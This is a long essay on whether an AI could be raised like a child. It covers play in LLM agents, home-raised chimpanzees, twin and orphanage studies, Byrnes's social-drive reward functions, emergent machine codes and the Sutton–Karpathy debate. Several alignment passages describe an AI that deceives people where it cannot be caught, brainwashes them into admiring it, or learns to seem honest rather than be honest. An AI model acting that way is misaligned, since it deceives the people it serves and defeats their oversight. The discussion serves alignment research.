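In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) planted complete solutions in the places where language-model agents were working. On one set of computer tasks, the agents found the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50% of cases. In another set, the documentation described one command as revealing the whole answer. The agents read this description in more than 90% of runs but tried the command in fewer than 7%, whereas a child would probably press a button with that label. The agents were looking for what they expected to need and took little notice of anything else. Some may have suspected a trick, but a curious agent would have investigated that too.

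Molinaro and colleagues gave their potion game to five models from 2025, with 50 runs each. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people while they could choose their own potions, largely because they kept repeating one recipe that worked. Their scores fell sharply in the surprise test, which covered all six potions. People succeeded 40% of the time during free play but got 64% right in the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception among the models and learned nearly every recipe, though its runs resembled one another far more than people do. Telling models to act like human participants made little difference.

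A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents alone on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of their surroundings and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Nobody gave them a task. A program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped, and every hour it reset the island and cleared their context, leaving only the notes they had written.

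Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours there. They built towers, climbed, threw cubes through the ring, and set up cubes as bowling pins. One drew a different picture on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Another claimed a record of 50 juggling catches, then checked and realised that the cubes had never really left its hands. It cancelled the record and started again under stricter rules. One agent arranged the cubes as a clock face and stood on it as the hour hand.

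These activities meet several of the usual criteria for play, including self-made rules, repetition with variation, and make-believe, and the agents learned from them. In later tests, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers in an hour, compared with 2 of 13 newcomers. The experienced agents also placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, while newcomers placed 3.5. After Cloos and colleagues deleted one agent's notes on how to make extra cubes, it typically built two towers instead of six. Notes could also do harm, as when one agent wrote that jumping was useless for climbing and never set foot on a hill.

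It is less clear what made the agents play. The instructions described them as curious and easily bored, but this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because five agents without the description took up a similar range of activities. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't fully explain the behaviour either, because the island was new and the agents learned from it. That rules out simple copying, but not a broader kind of imitation. The model was trained on text about castaways, bowling and sundials, and may continue the story of a lively character on an island much as an earlier model would continue "I am" with "hungry". Agents running GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did far less, even with the description. All three models were presumably trained on a great deal of text about play, so the difference may come from how their developers trained them afterwards.

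Amayuelas and colleagues would call a system "curious" only if it predicts how its surroundings will respond, improves those predictions as it acts, chooses actions in order to improve them, and keeps what it has learned. One of their proposed tests is to remove the signal that supposedly makes an agent curious and see whether it stops preferring informative actions. Nobody knows what to remove from the island agents. Some of them made predictions and ran sensible experiments. One guessed that a thrown cube keeps the thrower's speed, and checked this by throwing while falling. But it is still unknown whether they chose such actions in order to learn.

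### From curiosity to company

A general curiosity reward can produce a fair amount of play with objects. Agents trained with random network distillation sometimes jumped back and forth over a deadly rolling skull in Montezuma's Revenge after they had collected all the points they could reliably get. Baby Sophia's exploration of its own hands is another example. Such behaviour looks most like play while there is still something to discover, and it fades sooner than play does in children.

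Curiosity can lead a learner to interact with other agents. In 2006, Oudeyer and Kaplan put a small robot dog on a baby's play mat with a toy to bite, a toy to hit, and a second robot that copied its sounds. The dog's only reward was learning progress. It first moved at random, then concentrated on the toys, and later spent its time making sounds at the other robot. Burda and colleagues saw something similar when curious agents controlled both paddles in the video game Pong. The agents got no reward for scoring, and they kept the ball in play for longer and longer, until the rallies broke the program that ran the game.

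These are the best cases for the view that curiosity would be enough. People are much harder to predict than toys, so a learner rewarded for improving its predictions could find its family interesting for years. But it would value them only as a source of things to learn. Suppose it pulls its sister's hair, and its error in predicting her reaction falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The reward is 0.3 whether she laughs or cries, and a puzzle that produced the same fall in error would be worth as much to the learner as she is. Its interest in her would also shrink as it came to know her well, whereas children usually prefer a friend they have often played with to a stranger they could learn more from.

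This problem is worse for empowerment. A mother who responds differently to each of four calls gives the learner 2 bits of empowerment, the same as the toy with four buttons. A frightened younger brother who does whatever he is told offers more control than a friend with plans of his own, so the learner would have a reason to prefer the brother.

The rats show the difference most clearly because they play more after hours alone, even though time alone doesn't make a familiar partner any more informative. That pattern looks like hunger, and the same formula can describe it. Suppose a learner's level of play has a set point of 10, falls by 1 for every hour alone and rises by 3 with each bout of play. After six hours alone, the level has fallen from 10 to 4, and a bout that raises it to 7 gives a reward of 3. When the level is already 10, another bout raises it to 13 and gives a reward of −3,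 so the learner stops. Such a learner would seek company after time alone, however well it knew its partner.

That would be a play drive, and it would be short to write. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as playing with somebody. Rats appear to use a crude test, since Panksepp found that young rats chirp when a person tickles them, much as they do when they play together, and will chase the hand for more. An equally crude test in a machine might be satisfied by a recording of laughter. A better test would have to distinguish a sister who is enjoying the game from one who wants it to stop, and the learner would have to care about the difference.

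## Social drives and the limits of upbringing

A social drive is an innate reward that depends on what other people feel, including what they feel about the learner. A learner with such a drive might care whether its sister was enjoying the game. Byrnes thinks people owe much of their character to social drives. If he is right, two learners with different drives should turn out differently even if they are raised in the same home. Nobody has tested this with an AI, but several families have done something similar by raising chimpanzees at home.

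### Chimpanzees in the family

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg borrowed a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months with their son Donald, who was about two and a half months older. They had read about "wild children" who grew up without human company and never fully caught up. Nobody knew whether these children had lacked something from birth or had missed their chance to learn. The Kelloggs couldn't test this by leaving a child in the wild, so they raised an ape as if she were a human child. In *The Ape and the Child* (1933), they report that they never chained Gua or treated her as a pet, and that they constantly praised her and explained things to her.

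Gua learned to eat with a spoon, drink from a glass and open doors sooner than Donald. She was more obedient, and kissed people to be forgiven. By the end she responded to 58 spoken phrases and Donald to 68. The Kelloggs checked that she was listening to the words. She gave her food bark to "orange" even when the speaker stood in another room or used a gruff voice, but not to "grapefruit". But chimpanzees grow up faster than people, and the Kelloggs thought her general development matched that of a child at least twice her age.

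She never tried to copy a human word. She also explored objects less than Donald did, lost interest sooner and imitated less. But Donald imitated her. When his parents asked whether he wanted an orange, he answered with a version of her food bark, more promptly and consistently than she did.

The Kelloggs concluded that surroundings have a strong influence, since many of Gua's childlike habits would never have appeared in a cage. But what each learner picked up at home also depended on the learner. Donald copied sounds nobody had tried to teach him, while Gua ignored sounds his parents tried hard to teach her.

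Later attempts lasted longer. Keith and Catherine Hayes took in a chimpanzee called Viki a few days after her birth and kept her for six years. According to a chapter in *How Animals Communicate*, she learned four words, "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up", after the Hayeses had moved her lips into position and rewarded each approximation. Her voice was hoarse and she often used the words wrongly. Part of the problem was speech itself, so Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe signs from American Sign Language instead, with much more success. But Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, concluded in 1979 that apes' signing has no grammar. Nim's longest recorded utterance had sixteen signs, but these were mostly "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" repeated. Nim also lacked a stable home, since he had roughly 60 caregivers.

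A human upbringing makes apes better at imitation. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* (Subiaul, 2016) describes an experiment in which apes raised among people copied many simple, familiar actions, such as spinning an object, while other apes failed to copy most of them. Children aged 30 months were almost twice as accurate as the human-raised apes. Across the studies reviewed in the paper, apes of every background were poor at copying actions that were new to them.

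Growing up with people also seems to make chimpanzees less sociable with their own kind. Freeman and Ross (2014), in *The impact of atypical early histories on pet or performer chimpanzees*, observed 60 chimpanzees in zoos and sanctuaries. Those that had spent their first four years mainly with people later groomed others 2.4% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those that had grown up mainly with chimpanzees. The first group had only six animals, and the two groups did not differ clearly in aggression. The effect may not be permanent. *Behavioural Development of Three Former Pet Chimpanzees a Decade after Arrival* describes three that became more socially competent over about ten years in a sanctuary.

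These cases count against the idea that a loving home can make any capable learner human. They can't show which missing trait matters, because a chimpanzee differs from a child in its voice, memory and way of learning as well as its drives. Chimpanzees also form strong attachments without people, so a network with random weights would start with even less capacity to bond with a family than Gua had.

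### Twins and adopted children

Twin studies try to separate genes from upbringing among people. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually share a home. Let h² be the part of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, called heritability, and c² the part that goes with growing up in the same family. In the simplest model, the correlations between twins are

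r(identical) = h² + c²

r(fraternal) = h²/2 + c²

so that

h² = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]

c² = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical)

If identical twins correlate at 0.46 on a test of friendliness and fraternal twins at 0.23, then heritability (h²) is 0.46 and the effect of shared environment (c²) is zero. The remaining 0.54 comes from measurement error and from whatever else makes children in the same family different, such as illnesses, friends and luck.

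Real results for personality resemble this example. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined 2,748 publications covering more than 14 million pairs of twins and found an average heritability of 49% across all kinds of human traits. The same year, Tena Vukasović and Denis Bratko estimated the heritability of personality at about 40%. In 1990, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues had reported that identical twins were about as similar in personality when raised apart (a correlation of 0.50) as when raised together (0.49). Adopted children who grow up together hardly resemble one another in personality.

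The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The twin method assumes that parents don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones in ways that affect the result. In Vukasović and Bratko's analysis, twin studies gave a heritability of 47%, but family and adoption studies gave only 22%. The small effect of a shared home is the firmer finding, because the adoption studies support it too.

### Children without a family

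Studies of severe deprivation seem to point the other way. In the early 2000s, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah set up the Bucharest Early Intervention Project with 136 children, aged 6 to 31 months, living in Romanian institutions. They randomly assigned half of them to foster families, whom the project trained and supported. Without random assignment, adoptive parents might pick the healthiest children.

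| Group | Average IQ at 54 months | Secure attachment at 42 months |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to stay in institutions | 73 | 18% |
| Assigned to foster families | 81 | 49% |
| Never in an institution | 109 | 65% |

A securely attached child goes to a familiar caregiver for comfort and calms down when she gets it. The age at which children moved from an institution to a family also mattered. At 42 months, those who had moved before they were 18 months old scored 94 on average on a test of development, and those who had moved after 30 months scored 80. These figures probably understate the benefit of a family, because some of the children assigned to stay in institutions later left them, and the researchers still counted them in their original group.

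The project also produced rare experimental evidence about character. In 2015 Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported that, at about age 12, boys in the foster group were less callous than boys in the institutional group, meaning they showed more guilt and more concern for others. Girls showed no such difference. Among the boys, the difference was related to how well caregivers had responded when they were upset.

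Both sets of findings can be true, because c² measures how much the differences between families in a study contribute to the differences between children. Suppose each of the first four daily hours of responsive care adds 10 points to a child's kindness score, and further hours add nothing. In a study of families who all provide between five and nine hours, differences in care would explain none of the differences in kindness, but a child who got half an hour a day would score 35 points lower than the children in the study.

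For example, nearly every child in a twin study hears people talk all day, so hearing speech explains almost none of the differences between them, but that doesn't mean children can learn English without hearing it. The twin results therefore suggest only that one ordinary family is about as good as another for forming personality. An AI's family would be far from ordinary, and a model that trains on recordings gets no response to its distress, so the Bucharest study may be the better guide.

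### Who controls the reward

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that high heritability is compatible with children learning their values by reinforcement. A child learns from a reward function in her own head, which her genes largely set and her parents can't edit. Parents who hand out different rewards therefore won't necessarily produce different adults.

Parents are at a severe disadvantage even while the child is small. They can't see her thoughts, so they may praise her after she has secretly done something naughty, and the praise might not feel good to her or might even put her off. Byrnes imagines a child who enjoys thinking defiant thoughts. She might have 3,000 of them a day, while her parents may praise her a few times. Over eighteen years, that would be nearly 20 million rewards for defiance, against about 33,000 for obedience if her parents praised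 her five times a day.

The second part of his argument is that learning doesn't stop when childhood does. A simple rule from reinforcement learning illustrates this. Let V be how rewarding the learner expects some behaviour to be, r the reward it then gets, and α the speed of learning:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Suppose a girl practises the piano because her parents' praise makes it worth 1 to her, and that it would be worth 0 without the praise. If she leaves home and α is 0.1, V falls to 0.9 after one session without praise and to 0.12 after twenty. She may well give up the piano, however well the praise worked while she lived at home. As people move, change jobs and fall in love, they try other ways of living and tend to keep those that suit their own reward functions. Byrnes points out that the effects of parenting on behaviour fade as children grow up, and that whole societies can change their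 minds within one generation, as Americans did about gay marriage.

He allows for exceptions, such as accents and some childhood phobias. The rule above accounts for phobias fairly well, because a boy who is afraid of dogs and always avoids them never has the harmless encounters that would correct V. A commenter raised a broader version of this objection, that there are so many possible lives that early steps may keep a person in one region of them for good.

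How far this applies to a machine depends on its design. If developers freeze a model's weights after its upbringing, it can't unlearn its lessons the way the pianist does. If it keeps learning from rewards, its reward function will matter more over time and its childhood less. Unlike parents, developers also write the reward function, so parents' weak influence isn't evidence that developers can't shape a model's character. But developers who shape it through the reward function are playing the role of genes rather than parents.

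### Sympathy and approval

To decide what such a reward function should contain, we can look at what evolution put into ours, which Byrnes has spent years trying to work out. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a part whose workings the genes specify, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and holds the innate drives. He suggests that one circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces four kinds of reward, depending on whether a person regards someone as a friend or an enemy and whether the other person is thinking about her.

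| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

The circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes doesn't think neuroscientists have yet identified the groups of cells that would mark people as friends or enemies.

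He gives no formula for Sympathy Reward, but his description in *Social drives 1* amounts roughly to this:

r = t × a × f × e

Here t is 1 if the learner is thinking of the other as a person and 0 if not. The number a is the learner's bodily arousal, which reflects how much the other person seems to matter. The number f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and e runs from −1 for misery to 1 for delight, as the learner perceives it.

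The learner that pulled its sister's hair out of curiosity got a reward of 0.3 whether she laughed or cried. With Sympathy Reward added, her reaction matters:

| Case | t | a | f | e | Sympathy Reward | Total with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She laughs | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| She cries | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| She cries, but the learner ignores her | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.3 |
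| She cries, and the learner sees her as an enemy | 1 | 0.8 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| She cries, and the learner has very low arousal | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | −1 | −0.05 | 0.25 |

The learner now has a reason to stop when she cries, but it can also escape the penalty by looking away. Byrnes thinks human sympathy works this way too. People turn away from suffering, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or doing fine. He finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention, and thinks part of the answer is Approval Reward, since it is pleasant to imagine being admired for compassion.

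Neither reward needs the other person to be in the room. Byrnes explains this using the example of a spider. Genes can build a detector for a spider in plain view, but not for one that a person only believes is nearby. If fear depended only on the detector, closing one's eyes would bring relief. He proposes that the brain learns to predict the detector's signal from related thoughts, and that these predictions also trigger reward or punishment. In the same way, a child can feel bad about the misery of a friend who is miles away, or feel proud when she imagines her grandmother's approval. Byrnes uses this to explain how a wish for approval can lead to something like a conscience.

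Byrnes also uses the desire for approval to explain why people enforce rules that don't affect them. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, a reader objected that wanting approval explains why someone would be honest but not why she would punish liars. Byrnes answered that people get angry with anyone who makes their own lives worse, so everyone learns that anger at a behaviour is a sign of disliking it. If Carol admires Doris, and Doris values honesty, Carol can win Doris's approval by getting angry with a liar.

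### A sociopath's brain in a loving home

Byrnes gives the example of a child with a sociopath's brain raised in a loving family, where only the child's drives differ from the usual case. The child could learn language, understand its parents perfectly well and know what upsets them, and still grow into a sociopathic adult, as Viteri accepted.

The last row of the table above shows how this might happen. Byrnes suspects that people who resemble the sociopaths in films have unusually low bodily arousal from birth, and that others with the same diagnosis mainly have trouble with anger. When a is 0.05, the learner sees that its sister is crying, but her tears barely affect it, and its parents' disappointment would affect it just as little.

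Studies of children partly support him. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues estimated from twins that genes account for about two thirds of the difference between extremely callous seven-year-olds and other children, and that the home the twins shared had little effect. In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues studied 561 adopted toddlers. Those whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous, although they had had little contact with those mothers. But the inherited risk had less effect if the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child.

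So a loving home appears to help some children who inherit a risk of callousness, at least when they are very young. Most of these children presumably have weak social drives that warmth can act on, rather than none at all. If *a* were exactly zero, no amount of affection would change the sum, and the same is true for a network whose reward function has no such term.

### Doubts about copying the drives

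In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes asks what would happen if programmers gave these drives to a powerful AI that learned as the brain does. He would leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. He thinks Sympathy Reward would also be dangerous by itself, because an AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everybody to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward should counteract this by making the AI want to respect people's wishes and take pride in doing so, but he doesn't know how strong each reward should be.

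Byrnes's first worry about the combination is that the AI would care about the wrong things. Human brains seem to recognise people by crude signs such as faces, ways of walking and the sound of speech. These signs reliably pick out family members and exclude bacteria, but people disagree about cases in between, such as flies. An AI might feel nothing for humans, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would use ordinary machine learning to build detectors tuned specifically to people.

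Byrnes worries more about unequal power, which he discusses through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A vastly more capable AI could make plans in which getting caught was practically impossible, so nothing would hold it back. It might also brainwash people into admiring it. The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet cheerfully annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right, so he seems to be protecting his image of himself as an honest person. The optimist adds that people can care about how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they couldn't brainwash.

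Byrnes concludes that such pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way. An AI that learned to please one particular person would learn to seek that person's approval rather than to be honest, because the person would sometimes approve when the AI had not been honest. He expects "coming across as honest" to be easier to learn than honesty, because a learner that predicts people's reactions only needs to know how it comes across. This is a particular problem for anyone who hopes that prediction will produce good character. Byrnes prefers to start from an innate dislike of confusion, which he thinks made him want to find things out and tell others the truth. He hopes that an AI could come to take pride in the same habit, though he admits that the plan is convoluted.

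He also warns that human social drives have always operated in a human body and culture and at human speed. A change in speed alone could greatly alter their effect. To a learner running fifty times faster than a person, a friend who took ten seconds to smile would seem to take more than eight minutes, and the learner might think for what felt like hours between signs of approval.

The drives also limit what kind of upbringing would work. Byrnes suggests that an AI could get Sympathy Reward from watching videos of people, but could get Approval Reward only from live people who react to it. Nobody in a recording can be pleased with the learner, so Approval Reward would need an interactive environment, not just training data.

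### How much has to be innate?

Jacob Cannell, who has debated these questions with Byrnes, thinks far less of this needs to be built in. He argues that people learn social skills through curiosity and a drive for empowerment, both tempered by altruism. He explains status-seeking as a way to gain influence, guilt as regret at having harmed someone one cares about, and revenge as planning while angry. Byrnes answered that vengeful people crave revenge even when it ruins everything else they want, which is hard to explain as a learned strategy. He added that typical people, autistic people and sociopaths can all be highly competent, although their social drives differ widely, so the drives can't come from competence.

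Cannell and Byrnes disagree mainly about how many innate drives there are, and neither expects altruism to come from curiosity. Cannell accepts that anger and altruism have innate circuits, and says that the altruistic one may be fragile and hard to scale up. Byrnes later proposed a single circuit behind compassion, pride and much rule-following, though he still lists play, love and loneliness separately.

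Beren Millidge thinks that empathy could arise as a by-product of learning. He argues that a learner that has found its own pain bad will have a concept of pain, and since another person's pain resembles its own, it should find that bad too. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, as people do about tofu and feta. Under the learning rule above, if a sister's tears start with a value of −0.5 because they resemble the learner's own, but bring no penalty, their value will be about −0.06 after twenty occasions with α at 0.1. Empathy of this kind would fade unless something in the reward function kept renewing it.

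Gopnik starts with the caregivers in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*. She argues that most theories of morality are about bargains between equals, but a father gets nothing in return from a helpless baby. Instead, his own interests expand to include the baby's. Gopnik offers this mainly as a model for the people who will look after AIs, but I think it's more useful as a model for how AIs should treat people. Byrnes worries that human decency depends on roughly equal power, and parental care is the obvious case where it doesn't. If an AI is going to be much more powerful than people, its designers might do better to copy what makes parents kind to babies than what makes children want to please their parents, though nobody has written a reward function for parental kindness either.

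Yudkowsky and Soares are the most pessimistic. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that a little kindness and some lectures on the golden rule won't give an AI human morality, because human brains are predisposed to learn both cruelty and kindness. They also treat human empathy as an evolutionary accident that is unlikely to recur in AIs. The chimpanzee studies and the sociopath case support the first claim. They give less support to the second, because engineers could try to reproduce the accident deliberately, as Byrnes is doing.

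### Children who invented a language

Language offers a separate test of what children bring with them, because researchers can compare what children received with what they produced. Before the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua lived apart from one another and communicated with their families by improvised gestures. In 1977 a school in Managua began bringing deaf children together. The teachers tried to teach them Spanish through lip-reading, with little success, but the children gestured to one another in the playground and on the bus. Within a few years they had a shared set of signs, and younger children who arrived later turned it into a fuller language.

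In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek measured one step in this process. They showed a cartoon to 30 deaf Nicaraguans and asked them to describe it. In one scene, a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a hill. Hearing Spanish speakers' gestures showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, much as the event looks. The first generation of signers usually did the same, using separate signs in only about a quarter of their descriptions. Signers who had joined later, as young children, separated them about three quarters of the time. They had broken the event into parts they could recombine, so they could also use the sign for rolling to describe something rolling along a road.

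The children had the older pupils' signs and the gestures of hearing people to start from, but nobody gave them the grammar. They also seem to have needed company. Susan Goldin-Meadow has shown that a deaf child alone in a hearing family invents gestures with a consistent order, more structured than the mother's, but such systems stay much simpler than Nicaraguan Sign Language.

A next-token predictor in the younger children's position would have learned to match the older pupils' usage instead. If the older pupils separated the two signs 25% of the time, the predictor would minimise its loss by giving separate signs a probability of 0.25, for an average of 0.81 bits per description. Adopting the younger children's rate of 75% would raise its loss to 1.60 bits, so training would push it back towards 25%.

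Children often make language more regular than what they hear. In 2005, Carla Hudson Kam and Elissa Newport taught people an invented language in which small grammatical words appeared inconsistently. Adults mostly reproduced the inconsistency, while many of the children made up a regular rule. A small network trained on little data may also oversimplify, but the more accurately a model predicts, the more closely it will reproduce the inconsistencies in its training data.

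### Codes invented by machines

Artificial agents can invent codes too if something rewards them for being understood. In a typical game, a sender sees a picture and transmits a symbol, and a receiver has to pick out the right picture. Both start with random weights and get a reward when the receiver is right. With two pictures and two symbols, they succeed half the time at first. Each success makes both agents more likely to repeat what they did, so each symbol gradually comes to stand for one picture, with the pairing determined by chance.

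A code like this needn't have any grammar. Suppose there are sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes, and each message has two places with four possible symbols in each. The agents can give every object its own message in 16! ways, or about 21 trillion. Only 1,152 of these codes always use one place for colour and the other for shape. All of the roughly 21 trillion codes earn full reward, so the reward doesn't favour the orderly ones, which are outnumbered by about 18 billion to one.

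Satwik Kottur and colleagues found much the same problem in practice in 2017. Their agents asked and answered questions about objects that varied in shape, colour and style. When the agents had plenty of symbols, they scored perfectly on the objects they trained with but got only about a quarter of new combinations right. That rose to about three quarters when the researchers cut the number of symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between turns, which forced it to use each symbol consistently.

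Other experiments have produced codes with some order. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel's agents, which moved around a simple simulated world, developed separate symbols for actions, places and one another, and combined them into short instructions. But the codes can also be quite unlike a language. Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni found in 2018 that agents trained on photographs could still play successfully with pictures of random noise, so their symbols probably never meant "dog" or "chair". Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2019 that agents gave the most common items the longest messages, whereas people shorten the words they use most. At best, these codes resemble lists of labels in a fixed order, and they have shown nothing like the rules that signers in Managua use to mark who did what to whom.

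In 2019 Fushan Li and Michael Bowling made the agents' codes more systematic by regularly replacing the receiver with a new one that had to learn the code from the beginning. This worked because a code with regular parts is quicker to learn. New learners had a similar effect in Managua, but the children there wanted to talk about their families, their teachers and what had happened on the bus. The agents were still rewarded only for communicating about the pictures in the game, so they had no reason to tell each other about anything else.

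## Giving a childhood to a model already trained on human text

Unlike those agents, a pretrained language model can already use language and has been trained on text about families, teachers and buses. A more practical plan for an artificial childhood would use pretraining in place of what a child inherits and start the upbringing afterwards. In 2025, several well-known people in AI publicly argued about whether human text is a sensible starting point.

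### Sutton, Karpathy and Patel

In the interview *Richard Sutton*, the reinforcement learning pioneer told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models lack a goal, and that without a goal no action is better than any other. Text shows a model what a person did in some situation, but predicting the next token changes nothing in the world, so Sutton doesn't count it as a goal. He also denied that babies learn by imitation. They wave their hands and move their eyes, and nobody gives them examples of the movements to make.

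Patel objected that small children copy their mothers' mouth movements and words. He added that hunting seals in the Arctic takes too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the point about seals, but called such learning a small addition to the prediction and trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

Sutton is right about one important difference between babies and language models. A baby who hears "mama" doesn't hear the muscle movements that make the sound and has to find them by trying, whereas a language model is trained on the exact token it should have produced. But Sutton goes too far in denying that children imitate. Donald Kellogg picked up a chimpanzee's food bark even though nobody had tried to teach it to him.

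In *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel then put Sutton's view to Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from scratch either. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built that ability in. Engineers don't know how to rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate internet documents instead, which Karpathy calls "crappy evolution". He thinks this produces ghosts rather than animals, but that developers should make them more animal-like over time.

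Before strong language models existed, Karpathy worked at OpenAI on agents that used web pages through a keyboard and mouse. Without pretraining, such agents press keys more or less at random and almost never earn a reward, so they learn almost nothing. A model with random weights would have the same problem in a household. Suppose it chooses among 50,000 tokens, and its parents will reward the three tokens "I am hungry". The chance of producing them in one attempt is 1 in 50,000³, or 1 in 125 trillion. A pretrained model might say the sentence once in a few hundred attempts, which is often enough for the reward to have an effect. A newborn avoids this problem because she can cry from the first day, and her parents respond to it.

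In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel defends starting from imitation with the example of Go. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned without human games, was stronger than AlphaGo, which started from them. But AlphaGo was already better than any human, so the human games had not held it back very much. The example is weaker support for starting an upbringing from imitation, because the rules of Go define winning and so gave both programs the same goal. Family life has no rule that defines doing well, so a model's starting habits may matter more there.

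Patel also noticed that developers have reversed the natural order. Evolution first made agents with rewards, which then imitate selectively, whereas developers first make a pure imitator and add rewards later. A girl's drives filter what she takes in, so she copies the older brother she adores and ignores the neighbour she dislikes. A language model learns to continue both a bully's lines and a victim's before anyone rewards it for anything.

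### What a genome passes on

Patel pressed Karpathy on the comparison with evolution, because a genome is far too small to describe every connection in a brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes. A version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, nearly 190 times as much. Patel concluded that evolution supplies a way of learning but not the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the genome must compress a great deal, but said pretraining produces more than knowledge. A pretrained model can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt, and Karpathy would like to keep that ability while removing much of the memorised material.

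| | What a genome passes on | What text passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | Hunger, fear, an interest in company | Descriptions of people who have them |
| Body | A plan for growing one, with some reflexes | Nothing |
| Learning rules | How experience changes the brain | Some ability to learn within a prompt |
| Language | The capacity to learn one | Fluency in many |
| Knowledge | Very little | An enormous amount |
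| Characters | None ready-made | Millions, including fictional AIs |

Text and the genome have opposite strengths and weaknesses. The worst gap for an upbringing is in the first row, because a model that has read many accounts of hunger still has no hunger that food would satisfy.

Viteri came close to Byrnes's view that the genome passes on drives. He wondered whether people might be pretrained in some special way, but noted that babies aren't born knowing their ancestors' languages. He thought a whole pretrained model might be hard to encode in a genome, and that it could be easier to encode a reward function that leads each child to rebuild the model herself.

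A different comparison puts pretraining after birth. In 2024 Rhodri Cusack and colleagues argued that helpless infants are learning a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data before adapting it to particular jobs. They compared stages of brain development across species and found that human newborns' brains are not especially immature by that standard, although people often explain babies' helplessness that way. They proposed that babies spend the helpless months building general representations, which make later learning fast and flexible.

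If they are right, the zebra is a poor guide to human development, and pretraining resembles the first year of life more than it resembles evolution. This helps the practical plan, since a long period of mostly predictive learning would be a normal part of growing up. But a baby already has drives during that year. She chooses where to look, and somebody comes when she cries. A pretrained model missed that part of childhood and was trained on other people's accounts of it instead.

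### Viteri's kindergarten

Viteri planned to have pretrained models raise one another, at least at first. Their kindergarten would be the group he had described to Byrnes, whose members exchange messages while they learn from internet text. Different parts of the internet help predict each other, so what one model read could lower another's loss, and the others would stop attending to a model that misled them.

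Suppose a model gives four words an equal chance of coming next in its document, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. A neighbour tells it which word to expect, and it raises that word's probability to 97%, leaving 1% for each of the others. If the neighbour told the truth, the loss on the next word falls from 2 bits to 0.04. If the neighbour lied, the loss rises to 6.64 bits, and training pushes the model towards ignoring that neighbour in future.

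So the plan penalises only lies that the listener's own reading soon exposes. A model that was reliable about documents and deceitful about everything else would keep its listeners. Viteri's definition of communication makes this worse, because he measured it by how many times a message halves the listener's uncertainty. In the example, uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 0.24 whether the neighbour lied or not, so a lie that the listener believes counts as excellent communication until the listener discovers the truth.

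Byrnes objected that this was not a childhood, since children don't read 45 terabytes of text in the womb. Viteri answered that the form of the training data matters only as far as it is entangled with the world and with other people's minds. That is a fair reply about what a model can know, but it doesn't address Byrnes's complaint that these models speak as they do because people wrote that way.

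Byrnes then proposed a cleaner test, with random weights and no human language. Viteri thought transformers could still invent a language. He would first train them on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding an input that makes a program give a certain output, and then let them talk. The agents that have invented codes so far mostly ended up with labels, but they had no such training beforehand, so Viteri's version remains untried.

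Byrnes also objected that communicating well doesn't make anyone kind. He had known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths who communicated more than most people. Viteri replied that he saw nothing wrong with a sociopath who did no harm, and that those who lied to people or hurt them would reduce the communication around them and eventually die out. He gave the example of a sociopath who builds a company that benefits others, which he thought was a success in evolutionary terms. Even if it was, few parents would be satisfied with it. Viteri also admitted that it is hard to know which traits help a whole group communicate, which made his theory "conveniently hard to test".

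### Does reading shape character?

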